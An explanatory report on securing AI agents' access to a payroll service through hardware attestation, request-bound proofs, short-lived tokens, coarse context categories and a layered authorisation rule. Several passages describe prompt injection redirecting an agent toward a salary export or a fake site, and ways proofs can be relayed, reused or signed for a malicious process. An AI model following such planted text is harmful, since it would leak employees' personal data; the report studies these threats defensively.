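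Binding a quote to a connection also doesn't establish who owns the machine. The quote could come from a genuine, well-maintained laptop that belongs to someone else. Mihalcea and colleagues want evidence tied to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine. For the Lyon laptop, the attestation key in the company's device register serves as that identifier.

### The exact request and its expiry

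A proof may come from the right machine on the right connection and still be used for the wrong action. Suppose an agent proves which platform it runs on so that it can list departments, and then text planted in an email makes it request the salary file. If the proof covers only the connection, it is still valid for that second request.

*TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad et al., 2026) proposes tying an access token to one connection with the TLS exporter value and a signature from the client's key. This makes a stolen token useless on another connection, but Okutomi points out that it doesn't establish the task or the target. Adding a hash of the exact request establishes both.

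Tying a proof to the exact request is difficult in practice because two programs can read the same text differently. For example, if a request contains the field "month" twice, one program may take the first value and the other the last. Okutomi avoids this for the signed authorisation by hashing the bytes as received and forbidding the service to parse and rewrite them first. Another solution is a canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives every request only one valid written form.

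A request hash shows which action the agent's software asked for, but not whether the clerk wanted it. If planted text changes the agent's plan before the agent writes the request, the request will be wrong but the hash will still match it.

The proof also needs an expiry, or a permission from September could still work in October after the company has sold the laptop. Okutomi sets the expiry of an accepted result to the earliest one that applies. If the authorisation lasts a month, the attestation result ten minutes and the nonce 60 seconds, the payroll service can rely on the accepted result for only 60 seconds. *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)* (Barney, Pioli and Watson, 2026), a draft that expired in August 2026, proposed a similar limit. It describes single-use tokens that last at most 60 seconds and tie together the environment, session, nonce, sender and purpose. A token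 is invalid if any of these doesn't match. The draft also forbids the verifier to accept context that the agent merely states about itself.

### The payroll request, message by message

Suppose the Lyon laptop connects directly to the payroll service, and one key in its TPM identifies both the connection and the agent. Okutomi allows a key to have both roles only if the policy explicitly says so. The exchange could then go like this:

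1. In advance, the IT department signs a grant that lets the holder of the agent's key export the company's payroll file until the end of the month.
2. The laptop opens a TLS connection and authenticates with that key.
3. The agent's software sends the grant and its request to export the September payroll file.
4. The payroll service keeps the exact bytes of the request and replies with a nonce that is valid for 60 seconds.
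5. The laptop calculates the binding value $q$, gets a TPM quote with $q$ in its qualifying data, and signs the hashes with the agent's key. It sends all of this with the event log and the TPM's certification of the key.
6. The payroll service calculates $q$ for itself and forwards the evidence to the verifier, which checks the laptop's state and signs a result that includes $q$.
7. The service checks the signatures and hashes, then compares the company, agent, operation and file with its own expected values.
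8. It marks the nonce as used and sends the file over the same connection.

A slightly simplified version of Okutomi's calculation is

$$X = \text{Exporter}(\text{connection},\ \text{service} \,\|\, H(\text{grant}) \,\|\, H(\text{request}) \,\|\, \text{nonce})$$

$$q = H(\text{agent's public key} \,\|\, X)$$

where $X$ is the exporter value. The full version also records the length of each field, so that different sets of values can't run together into the same string. Because $q$ depends on every input, the Lyon laptop can't reuse this quote for another request, and the Toronto laptop can't use it at all. The order of the last step matters as well. If the service sent the file before marking the nonce as used, two copies of the same answer arriving together could both succeed.

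A failed check often has an innocent explanation:

| What the payroll service finds | What may have been diverted or reused | A possible honest cause |
|---|---|---|
| The nonce has been used | An old answer | The client tried again after a timeout |
| The exporter value doesn't match | A quote from another connection, perhaps from another machine | A gateway decrypted the traffic and opened a second connection |
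| The TPM doesn't certify the agent's key | A request signed on another machine | IT replaced the laptop's main board and didn't enrol the new TPM |
| The request hash doesn't match | A proof for another action | Software reformatted the request on its way |
| The nonce has expired | An answer that somebody held back | Attestation was slow |

Okutomi requires an accepted result to list things it doesn't prove, including that the action was correct and that it succeeded. For the payroll rule, the list should also include location, because nothing in this exchange proves that the laptop is in Lyon.

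### A formal relation and its four parts

In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández combine the same kinds of binding in the relation $R_{CVA}$. The agent presents a public statement

$$x = (id,\ h_q,\ h_c,\ pid,\ n,\ t)$$

where $id$ identifies the agent, $h_q$ and $h_c$ are hashes of the request and the context, $pid$ identifies a particular version of the policy, $n$ is a nonce and $t$ is a time. The agent keeps the matching details private, including its secret key, the request and the context. The relation holds only if all four of these conditions hold:

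$$R_{CVA} = \text{BindPrincipal} \wedge \text{BindRequest} \wedge \text{BindContext} \wedge \text{SatisfyPolicy}$$

Leaving out any one of them permits a different misuse:

| Omitted condition | What becomes possible | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| BindPrincipal | One agent uses another's proof | The calendar assistant presents the finance agent's proof |
| BindRequest | A valid proof authorises an unintended action | A proof for listing departments permits the export |
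| BindContext | A proof made in one context passes in another | A proof for a managed laptop accompanies a request from an unmanaged one |
| SatisfyPolicy | The proof no longer bears on the decision | The agent proves who it is and what it wants, but not that the rule allows it |

The service has to check freshness outside the relation because the check depends on memory of earlier requests. It must confirm that it hasn't seen $n$ before and that $t$ falls within an allowed period. The proof must cover both values, or somebody could attach a new nonce to an old proof.

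In the zero-knowledge variant, the agent proves that it knows private values satisfying the relation without revealing them. The payroll service could learn that the context meets the rule without learning which office the laptop is in. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández report a prototype that takes about 0.35 seconds to make a proof and 0.31 seconds to check it, including program startup, averaged over 20 runs of one small configuration. The prototype ties a proof to an agent and a plan, but doesn't implement context binding, which matters most for context claims. The security arguments are informal sketches.

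Even with context binding, a valid proof could cover a false context. The hash $h_c$ stops the agent from later swapping "Toronto" for "Lyon", but not from falsely writing "Lyon" initially. To prevent that, the proof would also have to show that a trusted party signed the same context value. A zero-knowledge proof can make a false value harder to notice, because the payroll service no longer sees a city to compare with the source address.

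### The Agent Authenticator

Passkeys solve part of this problem for people. A passkey is a key pair for a single website, usually held in secure hardware, and the browser identifies the requesting site to the hardware. Someone who lands on an imitation of their bank's website can't give it a usable signature, because its address doesn't match the bank's.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) is a design that adapts this idea to agents. The runtime, the program that launches the agent and owns its network connections, takes the browser's role. It reads the destination from the live TLS connection, so the model can request an action but can't choose the destination that the signature covers. A separate program, the authenticator, uses keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. If planted text sends the finance agent to an imitation of the payroll website, the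 authenticator has no key for that address. Planted text could still make the agent misuse the real payroll service, within the limits a person has approved.

A person sets those limits in a mandate, a signed statement of which services and actions the agent may use and until when. For each request, the authenticator signs a record that includes the destination, the service's challenge, a counter, the action and a hash of the mandate. The payroll service then checks, in order:

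1. The agent's credential exists and nobody has revoked it.
2. The destination in the record is the payroll service.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has gone up since the last request.
6. The mandate is the registered one and hasn't expired.
7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The hardware protects the key strongly enough for the service's policy.
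9. A person has approved this particular action, if the mandate requires it.

If everything passes, the service issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

The design revokes a credential when the counter hasn't gone up, because that suggests somebody has cloned the key. If an honest agent sends several requests at once and request 42 arrives before request 41, a service that applies this rule literally will revoke the agent's credential.

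The signed record also doesn't include an exporter value. It names the payroll service but not the particular connection, so this binding is looser than Okutomi's.

Nobody has built the full system, Ganesan reports no measurements, and the security analysis is informal. Ganesan also reviews reports of five real incidents, including a worm that stole developers' credentials, and estimates that the design would have blocked three and contained two, though a working version might not do as well.

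### Which process asked for the signature

Hardware can stop somebody from copying the agent's key, but, as Ganesan acknowledges, most desktop operating systems can't attest which process asked to use it. If a malicious program running under the clerk's account on the Lyon laptop can get the authenticator to sign, the payroll service will receive a signature over a fresh challenge, made with the right key on the right machine, and nothing in it will show that the wrong program asked for it.

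The authenticator is meant to sign only for processes that it launched, and to check their code signatures where the operating system supports this. Someone with administrator rights can defeat these software checks. They therefore provide some protection against a clerk, who normally isn't an administrator on a managed laptop, but little against an operator who owns and fully controls the machine. For high-risk actions, the design also requires approval from a person's own passkey, which a program on the laptop can't forge.

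In *Delegated authority, running locally*, a post for the password-manager company 1Password, Culea (2026) describes a similar partial solution. A trusted application checks the calling process's code signature on every request, then issues the process an identity token that lasts at most ten minutes. Culea says this narrows the gap without closing it and calls the whole architecture aspirational, though 1Password sells a product that uses parts of it.

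A code signature identifies a program's publisher. If the agent is a script, the signature may cover only the interpreter that runs it, and file measurements sometimes have the same limitation. Ganesan suggests studying lightweight virtual machines that each run a single agent and have their own attestation. The service would then have evidence about an environment that contains only the agent. Cloud TEEs can already provide such evidence.

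### Change after the check

All this evidence describes the laptop at the time of the check. If the finance agent connects at 9 a.m. and asks for the file at 4 p.m., the morning's quote may no longer be accurate. Mihalcea and colleagues write that frequent attestation can shorten this gap but can't eliminate it.

The payroll service can repeat the check at fixed intervals, whenever it has a reason to, or just before an important operation. Mihalcea and colleagues recommend checking just before high-impact actions such as payments, and give AI agents as an example. They want the new evidence to cover the agent's current permissions and configuration, and to arrive over the existing connection. The payroll service can then let the agent look up pay dates all day on the morning's evidence, and ask for a new quote before the agent exports salaries.

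If the connection drops, the laptop needs a new proof, because Okutomi treats a reconnection as a new connection even if the application continues the same session.

How long a bad change can go unnoticed depends on two intervals. Suppose the service repeats attestation every $T$ minutes and each permission lasts $L$ minutes. If the laptop changes just after a check, the service may issue a permission just before the next one, so the laptop could keep its access for almost

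$$T + L \text{ minutes}.$$

With $T = 10$ and $L = 1$, that is 11 minutes. Shortening the permission to 30 seconds hardly helps, but requiring new evidence with every permission removes most of the delay. This assumes attestation can detect the change, which it can't if planted text has altered only the agent's plan.

Short-lived permissions also limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. In Culea's design, an access token lasts about 15 minutes and a token for a single action about 60 seconds. Local agents get no refresh token, the long-lived credential that applications normally use to obtain new access tokens. Expiry limits the damage, too, when a clerk presses "stop" and the signal takes a while to reach some services.

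However, a token's expiry can't undo an export that has already finished. The salary file might download in two seconds, well within the life of a 60-second token. Short lifetimes are more useful for an agent that reads records throughout the day than for one that needs a single file.

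## Reducing context to coarse categories

By the end of the payroll exchange, the service holds far more detail than its rule uses. It has the laptop's source address, an event log listing every component the laptop measured as it started, and perhaps coordinates. The rule depends only on whether the laptop is in the EU, whether it uses the company network, and how well it protects its keys and software. A verifier could report only "EU, company network, level 2".

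Detailed context can harm the people and machines it describes, which is one reason to reduce it to coarse categories. A laptop's coordinates also show where the clerk is. Software versions show attackers which known vulnerabilities to try (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026, *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*). *RATS Privacy Framework*, a set of slides by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann for an IETF meeting, describes a hypothetical attacker who asks a key-storage device for its firmware version, learns that it lacks every fix since 2019, and breaks in. The attacker then asks for the version again to see whether the attack worked. The slides favor having the verifier send a result such as "baseline satisfied", with information about its freshness, instead of a list of components.

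A coarse result achieves little if the payroll service gets the details some other way. The laptop's evidence passes through the service, which could keep a copy. Ounsworth and Tschofenig want the laptop to encrypt the evidence so that only the verifier can read it. Their draft is at an early stage (described as rough in the slides), and they have asked the IETF's attestation working group to adopt it.

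Coarse values also make the rule easier to maintain. If the rule specified the kernel's hash, someone would have to edit it after every kernel update. If it uses "level 2" instead, only the verifier's reference values have to change. The same rule can also cover the Lyon laptop, a rented server in Frankfurt and the clerk's phone, even though their attestation formats differ.

### Existing scales and their values

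Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), define eight claims that a verifier can make about a machine. They cover its identity, configuration, running software, file system, hardware, memory protection, storage encryption and the data it receives from other systems. Each claim gets one whole number from −128 to 127, and every number belongs to one of four tiers:

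| Tier | Meaning | Standard values | Non-standard values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The verifier asserts nothing | −1, 0, 1 | |
| Affirming | The verifier supports this aspect of the machine | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | The verifier has a concern | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
| Contraindicated | The verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in this respect | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |

For hardware, 2 means it is genuine, 32 means it is genuine but has known vulnerabilities, and 97 means the verifier doesn't recognise it but should. If several values apply, the verifier must report one from the most serious tier.

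A program that reads these numbers should look up the tier instead of comparing sizes. The test "less than 32" accepts affirming values, but it also accepts all three values for "none" and every negative value, including those for contraindicated machines.

AR4SI comes from the IETF's attestation working group, so it has more standing than the individual drafts on agent tokens, but it isn't finished. Version 10, from May 2026, expires on 19 November 2026, and its privacy and security sections contain only placeholder text. None of its eight claims covers location or network type, so the company would have to define those categories itself.

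Ganesan's Agent Authenticator has a simpler scale, which mostly measures how well a machine protects the agent's keys:

| Level | Where the keys are |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud provider's identity for its workload |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave, but nothing isolates the host's software |
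| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with the runtime measured |

A service could require AL2 and a person's approval for publishing software, for example, without naming any manufacturer. But AL2 can't replace the payroll rule's condition that company IT manages the machine, because a stranger's laptop with a TPM also qualifies. AR4SI's identity claim is closer to what the company wants. A value of 2 means the verifier recognises this particular machine and has no record of it being compromised.

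Unlike the other two, Google's Play Integrity API is a working service. An Android app requests a verdict, and the app's server reads labels from it. Android Developers' *Integrity verdicts* gave these definitions in March 2026:

| Label | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY` | The device passes basic checks, but its bootloader may be unlocked and Google may not have certified it. On Android 13 and later, the only requirement is that the attestation leads back to Google |
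| `MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY` | A genuine, certified device. On Android 13 and later, the hardware must also prove that the bootloader is locked and the system is a certified manufacturer's version |
| `MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY` | On Android 13 and later, everything in the row above plus security updates from the last year for every part of the system. On older versions, hardware-backed proof of boot integrity, with no condition on updates |
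| `MEETS_VIRTUAL_INTEGRITY` | An emulator that passes system checks, for apps released to Google Play Games for PC |
| No label | Signs of attack or compromise, or an emulator that fails the checks |

A phone receives every label whose conditions it meets. Developers have to opt in to see the basic and strong labels.

### How much a category reveals

Information theory gives a way to compare a category with a precise reading. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Suppose the verifier chooses from five regions, three network types and four assurance levels. That gives

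$$5 \times 3 \times 4 = 60 \text{ combinations}, \qquad \log_2 60 \approx 5.9 \text{ bits}.$$

The Earth's surface is about 510 million km², or $5.1 \times 10^{10}$ squares with sides of 100 m. A position accurate to one such square therefore contains

$$\log_2 (5.1 \times 10^{10}) \approx 35.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Leaving out the oceans would subtract less than 2 bits. If 10,000 agents were spread evenly over the 60 combinations, each combination would contain about 167 of them. There are about 5 million squares for every agent, so a position would usually identify a single agent.

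A report can reveal at most 5.9 bits on average, but a rare combination can reveal more. Suppose only one of the company's 500 laptops is outside the EU on remote access. A report of that combination reveals $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits and identifies the laptop.

Repeated reports can also reveal more than a single one. Six unrelated reports from the same machine could contain up to 35.4 bits, about as much as one precise position. A laptop that never leaves Lyon sends the same report each time, so the later ones add almost nothing, but one that travels from Lyon to Toronto and then Singapore sends a more distinctive sequence.

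### What links one report to the next

Assembling such a sequence requires knowing which reports came from the same machine, and the attestation key usually makes this easy. AR4SI requires the signed result to identify the environment that the verifier checked, so "EU, company network, level 2" arrives with an identifier unique to that machine. Two services that receive the same key from the laptop can combine their records. Ganesan acknowledges that using a separate signing key for each service doesn't prevent this, because the hardware attestation is still linkable, and that sending only a level is a partial remedy.

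Other details can link reports even without a key. Ounsworth and Tschofenig list the issuer, time of issue, validity period and policy identifier among them. They recommend short validity periods and a different identifier for each service. The payroll service also sees the source address of every connection, however coarse the attestation result is. But a company gateway hides individual laptops behind a shared address.

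Android's device recall feature, which was still in beta, shows how much information a little metadata can add. It lets a developer store three bits for a device and read them again after someone reinstalls the app. For example, the developer can mark a phone used for fraud without keeping its serial number. But Google also reports the month the developer last set each bit. Over two years, each bit could be off or have one of 24 dates, which gives $25^3 = 15{,}625$ combinations, or almost 14 bits of information instead of three.

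### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential lets a machine prove that somebody approved it without revealing which approved machine it is. Ounsworth and Tschofenig suggest Privacy Pass, a set of IETF specifications, as a possible model. An issuer checks the machine in detail and gives it tokens. The machine later presents a token to a service, which learns only that the issuer approved the machine that received it.

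The issuer signs each token without seeing it, so it can't recognise the token later. One version uses blind RSA signatures. In simplified form, the issuer has a public key $(N, e)$ and a private exponent $d$, and the machine chooses a random token $t$ and a random blinding number $r$:

1. The machine sends $b = H(t) \cdot r^e \bmod N$, where $H$ is a hash function.
2. The issuer returns $b^d = H(t)^d \cdot r \bmod N$.
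3. The machine divides by $r$, which leaves $H(t)^d \bmod N$, a valid signature on $t$.

Since $r$ is random, the issuer learns nothing about $t$ from $b$. If the service and the issuer later compare records, they can't tell from the signature which machine requested the token. To include a category, the issuer can simply use a separate signing key for each one, but a category with only one machine still identifies that machine.

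Direct Anonymous Attestation applies a similar idea to evidence from hardware. An issuer admits many TPMs to a group, and a TPM's signature proves that it belongs to the group without showing which member it is. An IETF (2026) draft adds this issuer to the standard attestation roles.

Ounsworth and Tschofenig warn that even with these methods, small groups, timing and network addresses can connect a token to its holder. Anonymity also weakens the protections against relay, which depend on a key the payroll service can recognise. If nothing ties a token to a machine, the Lyon laptop can pass it to the Toronto laptop. For salary exports, the company is better off with recognisable keys, since it owns the laptops and wants a log that names them. Anonymous credentials make more sense for a public website that only needs to check whether a visitor's software meets some standard.

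### Whether a coarse value is any more reliable

Reducing a value to a category doesn't make it true, and a false region is easier to invent than false coordinates. With five regions, a random guess is right one time in five, and anyone who has read the rule knows which region to claim.

Someone other than the agent and its operator has to assign and sign the category, as with a precise value. The verifier should compare the precise readings before reducing them to a category. If the laptop sends only "EU", the verifier can't detect that the laptop's coordinates are in Lyon while its source address is in Toronto.

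Coarse categories remove the gain from lies within a category, but not from lies that cross into another. If clerks in the EU can open a payroll file, a clerk in Lyon gains nothing by claiming to be in Paris, but a clerk in Toronto can still get the whole file by claiming to be in either city.

A broad category also makes an old proof easier to reuse, because a statement like "in the EU" is true of far more requests than "near this café". In a study of location proofs, Ootani simulated an app that unlocks digital items at particular places. If requests shared a nonce, the busy urban sites had between 110 and 506 pairs of items per minute where a proof for one could also unlock the other. To prevent this, Ootani put the item's identity, the policy version and the session into the proof, which added no measurable time. The hash of the request has a similar purpose in the payroll exchange.

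### Borders and cut-offs

A small measurement error can put a machine near a border in the wrong category. Suppose a check places a laptop within 10 km of some point. The verifier can report "EU" if that whole circle is inside the EU, "outside" if none of it is, and "unknown" if the circle crosses the border. Mobile operators can similarly report a partial match. An employee who works from home in Annemasse, a French town on the edge of Geneva, would get "unknown" every time.

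Only borders between categories cause this problem. Strasbourg is on the border between France and Germany, so a rule with a category for each country would often give uncertain results there. A rule that only distinguishes the EU from everywhere else would not, because both countries are in the EU.

The company also has to define its regions carefully. French Guiana is in South America but belongs to the EU, while a vendor's "Europe" might include London and Zurich, which are outside the EU. EU membership also changes, and the UK left in 2020. The attestation result should therefore identify which version of the list the verifier used.

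Cut-offs in time or quantity have similar effects. A phone with Android 13 can lose the strong label overnight because its last security update is now more than a year old, although nothing on the phone has changed. Google also groups phones by how many verdicts an app has requested in the last hour. Ten standard requests put a phone in level 1, and eleven put it in level 2. For the older "classic" requests, level 2 starts at six, so a developer who uses both types can't interpret the levels the same way for each.

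### Differences that a category hides

Two machines in the same category can differ in ways that matter to the payroll service. AR4SI has two affirming values for running software. A value of 2 means that the machine loaded only approved software during and after boot, while 3 covers only the boot process. The finance agent starts after boot, so a rule that accepts any affirming value could permit an export from a machine where nobody checked the agent's code.

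Ganesan's AL2 includes both a laptop with a TPM and an iPhone with App Attest, but only the TPM can provide a record of what the machine loaded at startup. AL2's definition also concerns the keys more than the operating system, so an altered kernel wouldn't necessarily lower the level.

Google's strong label has different requirements for older and newer phones. An Android 12 phone can have it after years without a security update, but an Android 13 phone can't. Google recommends that developers also check the Android version, a detail the label was supposed to make unnecessary.

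The meaning of a category can also change. Android Developers Blog (2024) announced the update requirement for the strong label in December 2024, and Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* records that Google moved every app to the new verdicts in May 2025. A company that required the strong label got a stricter rule that month without editing its own policy. The change did benefit privacy, since Google expected to collect and evaluate about 90% fewer device signals on its servers.

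Different verifiers may also use the same value for different checks. AR4SI leaves each verifier to publish how it evaluates machines and doesn't require proof of how the verifier reached a particular value. Before the payroll service accepts a second verifier, someone should compare the two methods.

### The value "unknown"

The scale also needs a value for cases where the verifier can't assign a category. AR4SI has three. A 0 means the evidence wasn't enough for a conclusion, a 1 means it contained something the verifier couldn't evaluate, and a −1 means the verifier malfunctioned. All three leave the payroll service without a finding, but the difference between them helps whoever has to fix the problem. If every new laptop gets a 1, for example, the verifier probably needs an update.

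Sokolov likewise treats the "none" tier as inconclusive. In that scheme, old evidence is a separate condition, because a verifier may have affirmed the machine's state when the evidence was new.

A blank field is a poor way to represent "unknown" because developers can confuse it with a failed check. In a Play Integrity verdict, a blank device label means that the phone failed every check, but a blank result for risky apps means that Google didn't evaluate them.

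A verifier should also record "unknown" separately from the lowest level, AL0, which means that it found the keys in ordinary software. If it reported AL0 whenever it malfunctioned, a service that permits harmless actions at AL0 would permit them for machines that nobody had checked. Adding a separate "unknown" value to each part of the earlier example gives $6 \times 4 \times 5 = 120$ combinations and requires one extra bit.

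### Choosing the categories

Voit and colleagues include only values that could lead to different outcomes. The company can use the same principle to design its own scale:

1. List the actions that agents request and the possible decisions for each.
2. Write down the values that the checks can distinguish, and the decision each value leads to for every action.
3. Merge values that lead to the same decisions throughout.
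4. Name the party that will assign and sign each remaining value. If nobody independent can do it, the value shouldn't help to obtain a permission.
5. Define the borders and cut-offs, add "unknown", and give the definitions a version number.
6. Count the machines in each combination to see which ones a report would single out.
7. Replay past requests with the precise values and then with the categories. Any request that gets a different decision points to a merge that went too far.

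Suppose agents ask the payroll service to look up pay dates or to export the payroll file. The table gives the decision for each value when all the other conditions are satisfied:

| Value | Look up pay dates | Export payroll file | Category after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Permit | Permit | EU |
| Any of the other four regions | Permit | Refuse | Outside the EU |
| Office network | Permit | Permit | Office |
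| Remote access through the gateway | Permit | Ask a person | Remote access |
| Any other network | Refuse | Refuse | Other |
| AL0 | Refuse | Refuse | AL0 |
| AL1 | Permit | Refuse | AL1 |
| AL2 or AL3 | Permit | Permit | AL2 or higher |

This leaves $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ combinations, or about 4.2 bits, before adding "unknown". The company has to consider combinations as well as single values. If it let AL3 machines export over remote access without a person's approval, AL3 would need its own category.

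The verifier could go further and report only "permit", "ask a person" or "refuse" for the action. That would reveal at most 1.6 bits, but the payroll service could no longer tell the clerk whether to change networks or call IT. The verifier would also need the company's rules, and somebody would have to update it whenever the rules changed. For a rule that the company expects to revise, reporting one of the 18 combinations is probably better, even though it can reveal 2.6 more bits.

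## Deciding what to permit on the evidence

After the checks, the payroll service has a few values, such as "EU, remote access, AL2 or higher", and a record of who signed each one and when. It must then determine which values are enough for each action and what to do if one is missing.

No standard yet sets out which evidence to require, or when, so the company has to write its own rule. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and asked for comments. According to *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Biometric Update's report from the Authenticate 2026 conference, the centre received about 650 responses, and NIST has since published a summary. NIST is looking first for baseline requirements, such as how to identify agents, distinguish them from people and establish who delegated authority to them. Ryan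 Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, told the conference that more people favour evolving existing standards than breaking with them.

### How much evidence an action needs

The amount of evidence should depend on what happens if the context is false and the service permits the action anyway. Suppose the payroll service offers agents three actions:

| Action | Harm if the context is false | Evidence required |
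|---|---|---|
| Look up pay dates | Almost none, since every employee knows them | AL1 or higher, over the office network or remote access |
| Export department totals | Some, because an outsider learns the wage bill | A managed machine at AL2 or higher, over the office network or remote access |
| Export the payroll file | Serious for every employee, and nobody can recall a copy | Everything above, and proof that the data stays in the EU |

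The totals contain no names or bank accounts, but the total for a one-person department is that person's salary. The service should therefore leave out very small departments.

Only the payroll file has a location condition, because pay dates and totals contain no personal data. Checking a clerk's location before telling her when she gets paid would collect information about her for no purpose.

A service could instead give each piece of evidence points and permit any request whose total reaches a threshold. Suppose AL3 is worth 40 points, the company network 30 and an EU location 30, and the export needs 70. A well-protected machine on the company network would then pass even if it were outside the EU. Strong evidence for one condition can make up for missing evidence for another, although the conditions protect against different harms. The payroll rule should therefore require each condition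 separately.

### Missing, stale and contradictory evidence

Evidence can be missing because the client doesn't support attestation, the verifier is down, or someone withheld it. The payroll service usually can't tell which. Missing evidence should never get a better outcome than unfavourable evidence. Otherwise, a machine that would fail the check would do better by sending nothing.

This policy causes a problem if the verifier fails on the last day of the month, when the company has to pay its staff. The company should decide in advance what happens then. For example, the payroll manager could download the file in person at the office, and IT could review the log the next day. Without such a procedure, somebody will probably switch the check off for the evening and may forget to switch it back on.

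Stale evidence is easier to deal with, since the service can send a new nonce and ask again. The acceptable age of evidence depends on how quickly the fact can change. A laptop usually stays in IT's register for years, but it can move from the office network to a café's within minutes.

Evidence can also stop applying before it expires. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats validity and applicability as separate conditions and counts evidence only if it meets both. Suppose that at 9:00 the company's gateway signs a statement, valid for an hour, that the agent's laptop is on the Lyon office network. At 9:30 the laptop reconnects from a hotel. The statement is still genuine and in date, but it describes a connection that has ended. The service can't tell this from the expiry time alone, so it has to compare the statement with the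 current connection.

When two pieces of evidence disagree, the service should first check whether they describe the same thing. A location in Toronto for a clerk's phone and one in Dublin for a hosted browser can both be correct. The disagreement may also have a known explanation. If the company has given the payroll service a list of its gateway's exit addresses, an American address on that list doesn't contradict a signed statement that the connection began in Lyon.

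If the conflict remains, the service should keep the unfavourable result and limit the number of attempts, so that the requester can't simply retry until a check passes. Suppose a check misses 5% of false claims, and its errors on repeated attempts are independent. A false claim submitted ten times then has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$.

### When to refuse, narrow or step up

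The service should refuse if reliable evidence shows that a condition is false and no smaller version of the action would be acceptable. A laptop with an unrecognised kernel should get neither the file nor the totals.

Narrowing means permitting a smaller action than the agent requested. The smaller action should leave out whatever the unproven condition was meant to protect. If the service can't establish that the machine is in the EU, it can offer payroll totals, because the company would be willing to send those to a machine in Toronto. The first 50 rows of the payroll file would not be a suitable substitute, because they still contain individual salaries.

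Stepping up means asking for stronger evidence or a person's approval. It's useful when there is probably an honest explanation and the honest requester can supply something that a false claimant generally can't. Asking the laptop to fill in its region field again doesn't help, because a false claimant could do that too.

A person's approval helps only if that person has information the service lacks. The payroll manager may know that the clerk is working from home in Lyon this week, and can confirm it if the prompt shows where the request appears to come from. If the prompt reads only "Approve export?", the manager has nothing to check.

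The approval also has to come from the person, not the agent. Biometric Update reports that at the same conference, Dominic Forrest of iProov argued that a passkey or password alone doesn't show whether a human or an agent approved something. He recommends proof that an agent can't produce, such as a live face. iProov sells face verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable if the agent can operate the device that holds the passkey. Approval on the manager's own phone is safer than approval on the laptop that runs the agent.

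### The finished payroll rule

The full rule for exporting the payroll file looks like this:

| Condition | Evidence the service accepts | Oldest accepted | If missing or unknown | If it fails or conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finance agent sent this exact request | The agent key's signature over the request and a nonce, under a current grant from IT | 60 seconds | Refuse | Refuse and alert IT |
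| IT manages the machine, which runs approved software at AL2 or higher | A verifier's result for a quote signed with the key in IT's register, covering the agent's files | 60 seconds | Ask once more, then refuse | Refuse and alert IT |
| The request came over the company network | The gateway's signed statement about how the connection entered | The current connection | Refuse | Remote access: ask the payroll manager. Any other network: refuse |
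| The machine that downloads the file is in the EU | The office named in the gateway's statement or, for remote access, the country of the address from which the connection entered | The current connection | Offer totals | Outside the EU: offer totals. Sources disagree: ask the payroll manager |
| The machine that runs the agent is in the EU | The evidence above if it is the same machine, otherwise the cloud provider's signed statement of the region | One day | Offer totals | Offer totals |
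| Every model given the contents runs in the EU | The agent's measured configuration, which allows only models whose providers have committed to processing data in the EU | IT's last review, within six months | Offer totals | Offer totals |

If the rows lead to different outcomes, the service applies the most restrictive one. Refusal is the most restrictive, followed by totals, then asking the manager. The manager therefore can't approve an export to a machine known to be outside the EU.

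The clerk in the Lyon office gets the file without anyone's approval, even if her traffic leaves through New York, because the gateway's statement names Lyon. Her colleague in New York, who used to get the file by connecting through the Lyon exit, now gets totals instead, as does the clerk visiting Toronto. The employee who works from home in Annemasse connects from a French address, so the manager has to approve her export once a month, which is a small burden.

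The rows aren't equally strong. The first two depend on cryptographic keys and fresh measurements, while the last depends on a model provider keeping its promise. The rule also relies on the gateway to link its statement to the right laptop.

### What a flag means when most requests are honest

Suppose the payroll service receives 10,000 requests, and 1% of them rest on false context. A check catches 95% of the false ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 95 of the 100 false requests and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones:

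$$\frac{95}{95 + 198} \approx 32\%.$$

Even at 95% accuracy, only about a third of the flags are right. Honest requests are so much more common than false ones that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces most of the flags. If only 0.1% of requests were false, fewer than 5% of the flags would be right.

The check is still useful. Of the 9,707 requests it doesn't flag, 5 are false, or about 0.05%, down from 1% before the check. Whether 5 is acceptable depends on the action. Five improper lookups of pay dates would do no harm, but improperly releasing the payroll file five times would do serious harm.

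Improving the catch rate from 95% to 99% would leave 1 false request undetected instead of 5, but the share of correct flags would barely change, at 33%. Cutting wrong flags from 2% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 66%. The company can often do this with little effort. For example, if a few people behind one VPN cause most of the wrong flags, listing that VPN's addresses would remove those flags.

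Suppose the service adds a second check that catches 90% of false requests and also wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If the errors of the two checks are independent, the results depend on how the service combines them:

| When the service flags a request | False requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right | False requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first check objects | 95 | 198 | 32% | 5 |
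| Either check objects | 99.5 | 392 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Both checks object | 85.5 | 4 | 96% | 14.5 |

For the payroll file, the second row is the safer choice if a flag leads to a step-up and not to an accusation. The third row would be better for deciding whom to investigate.

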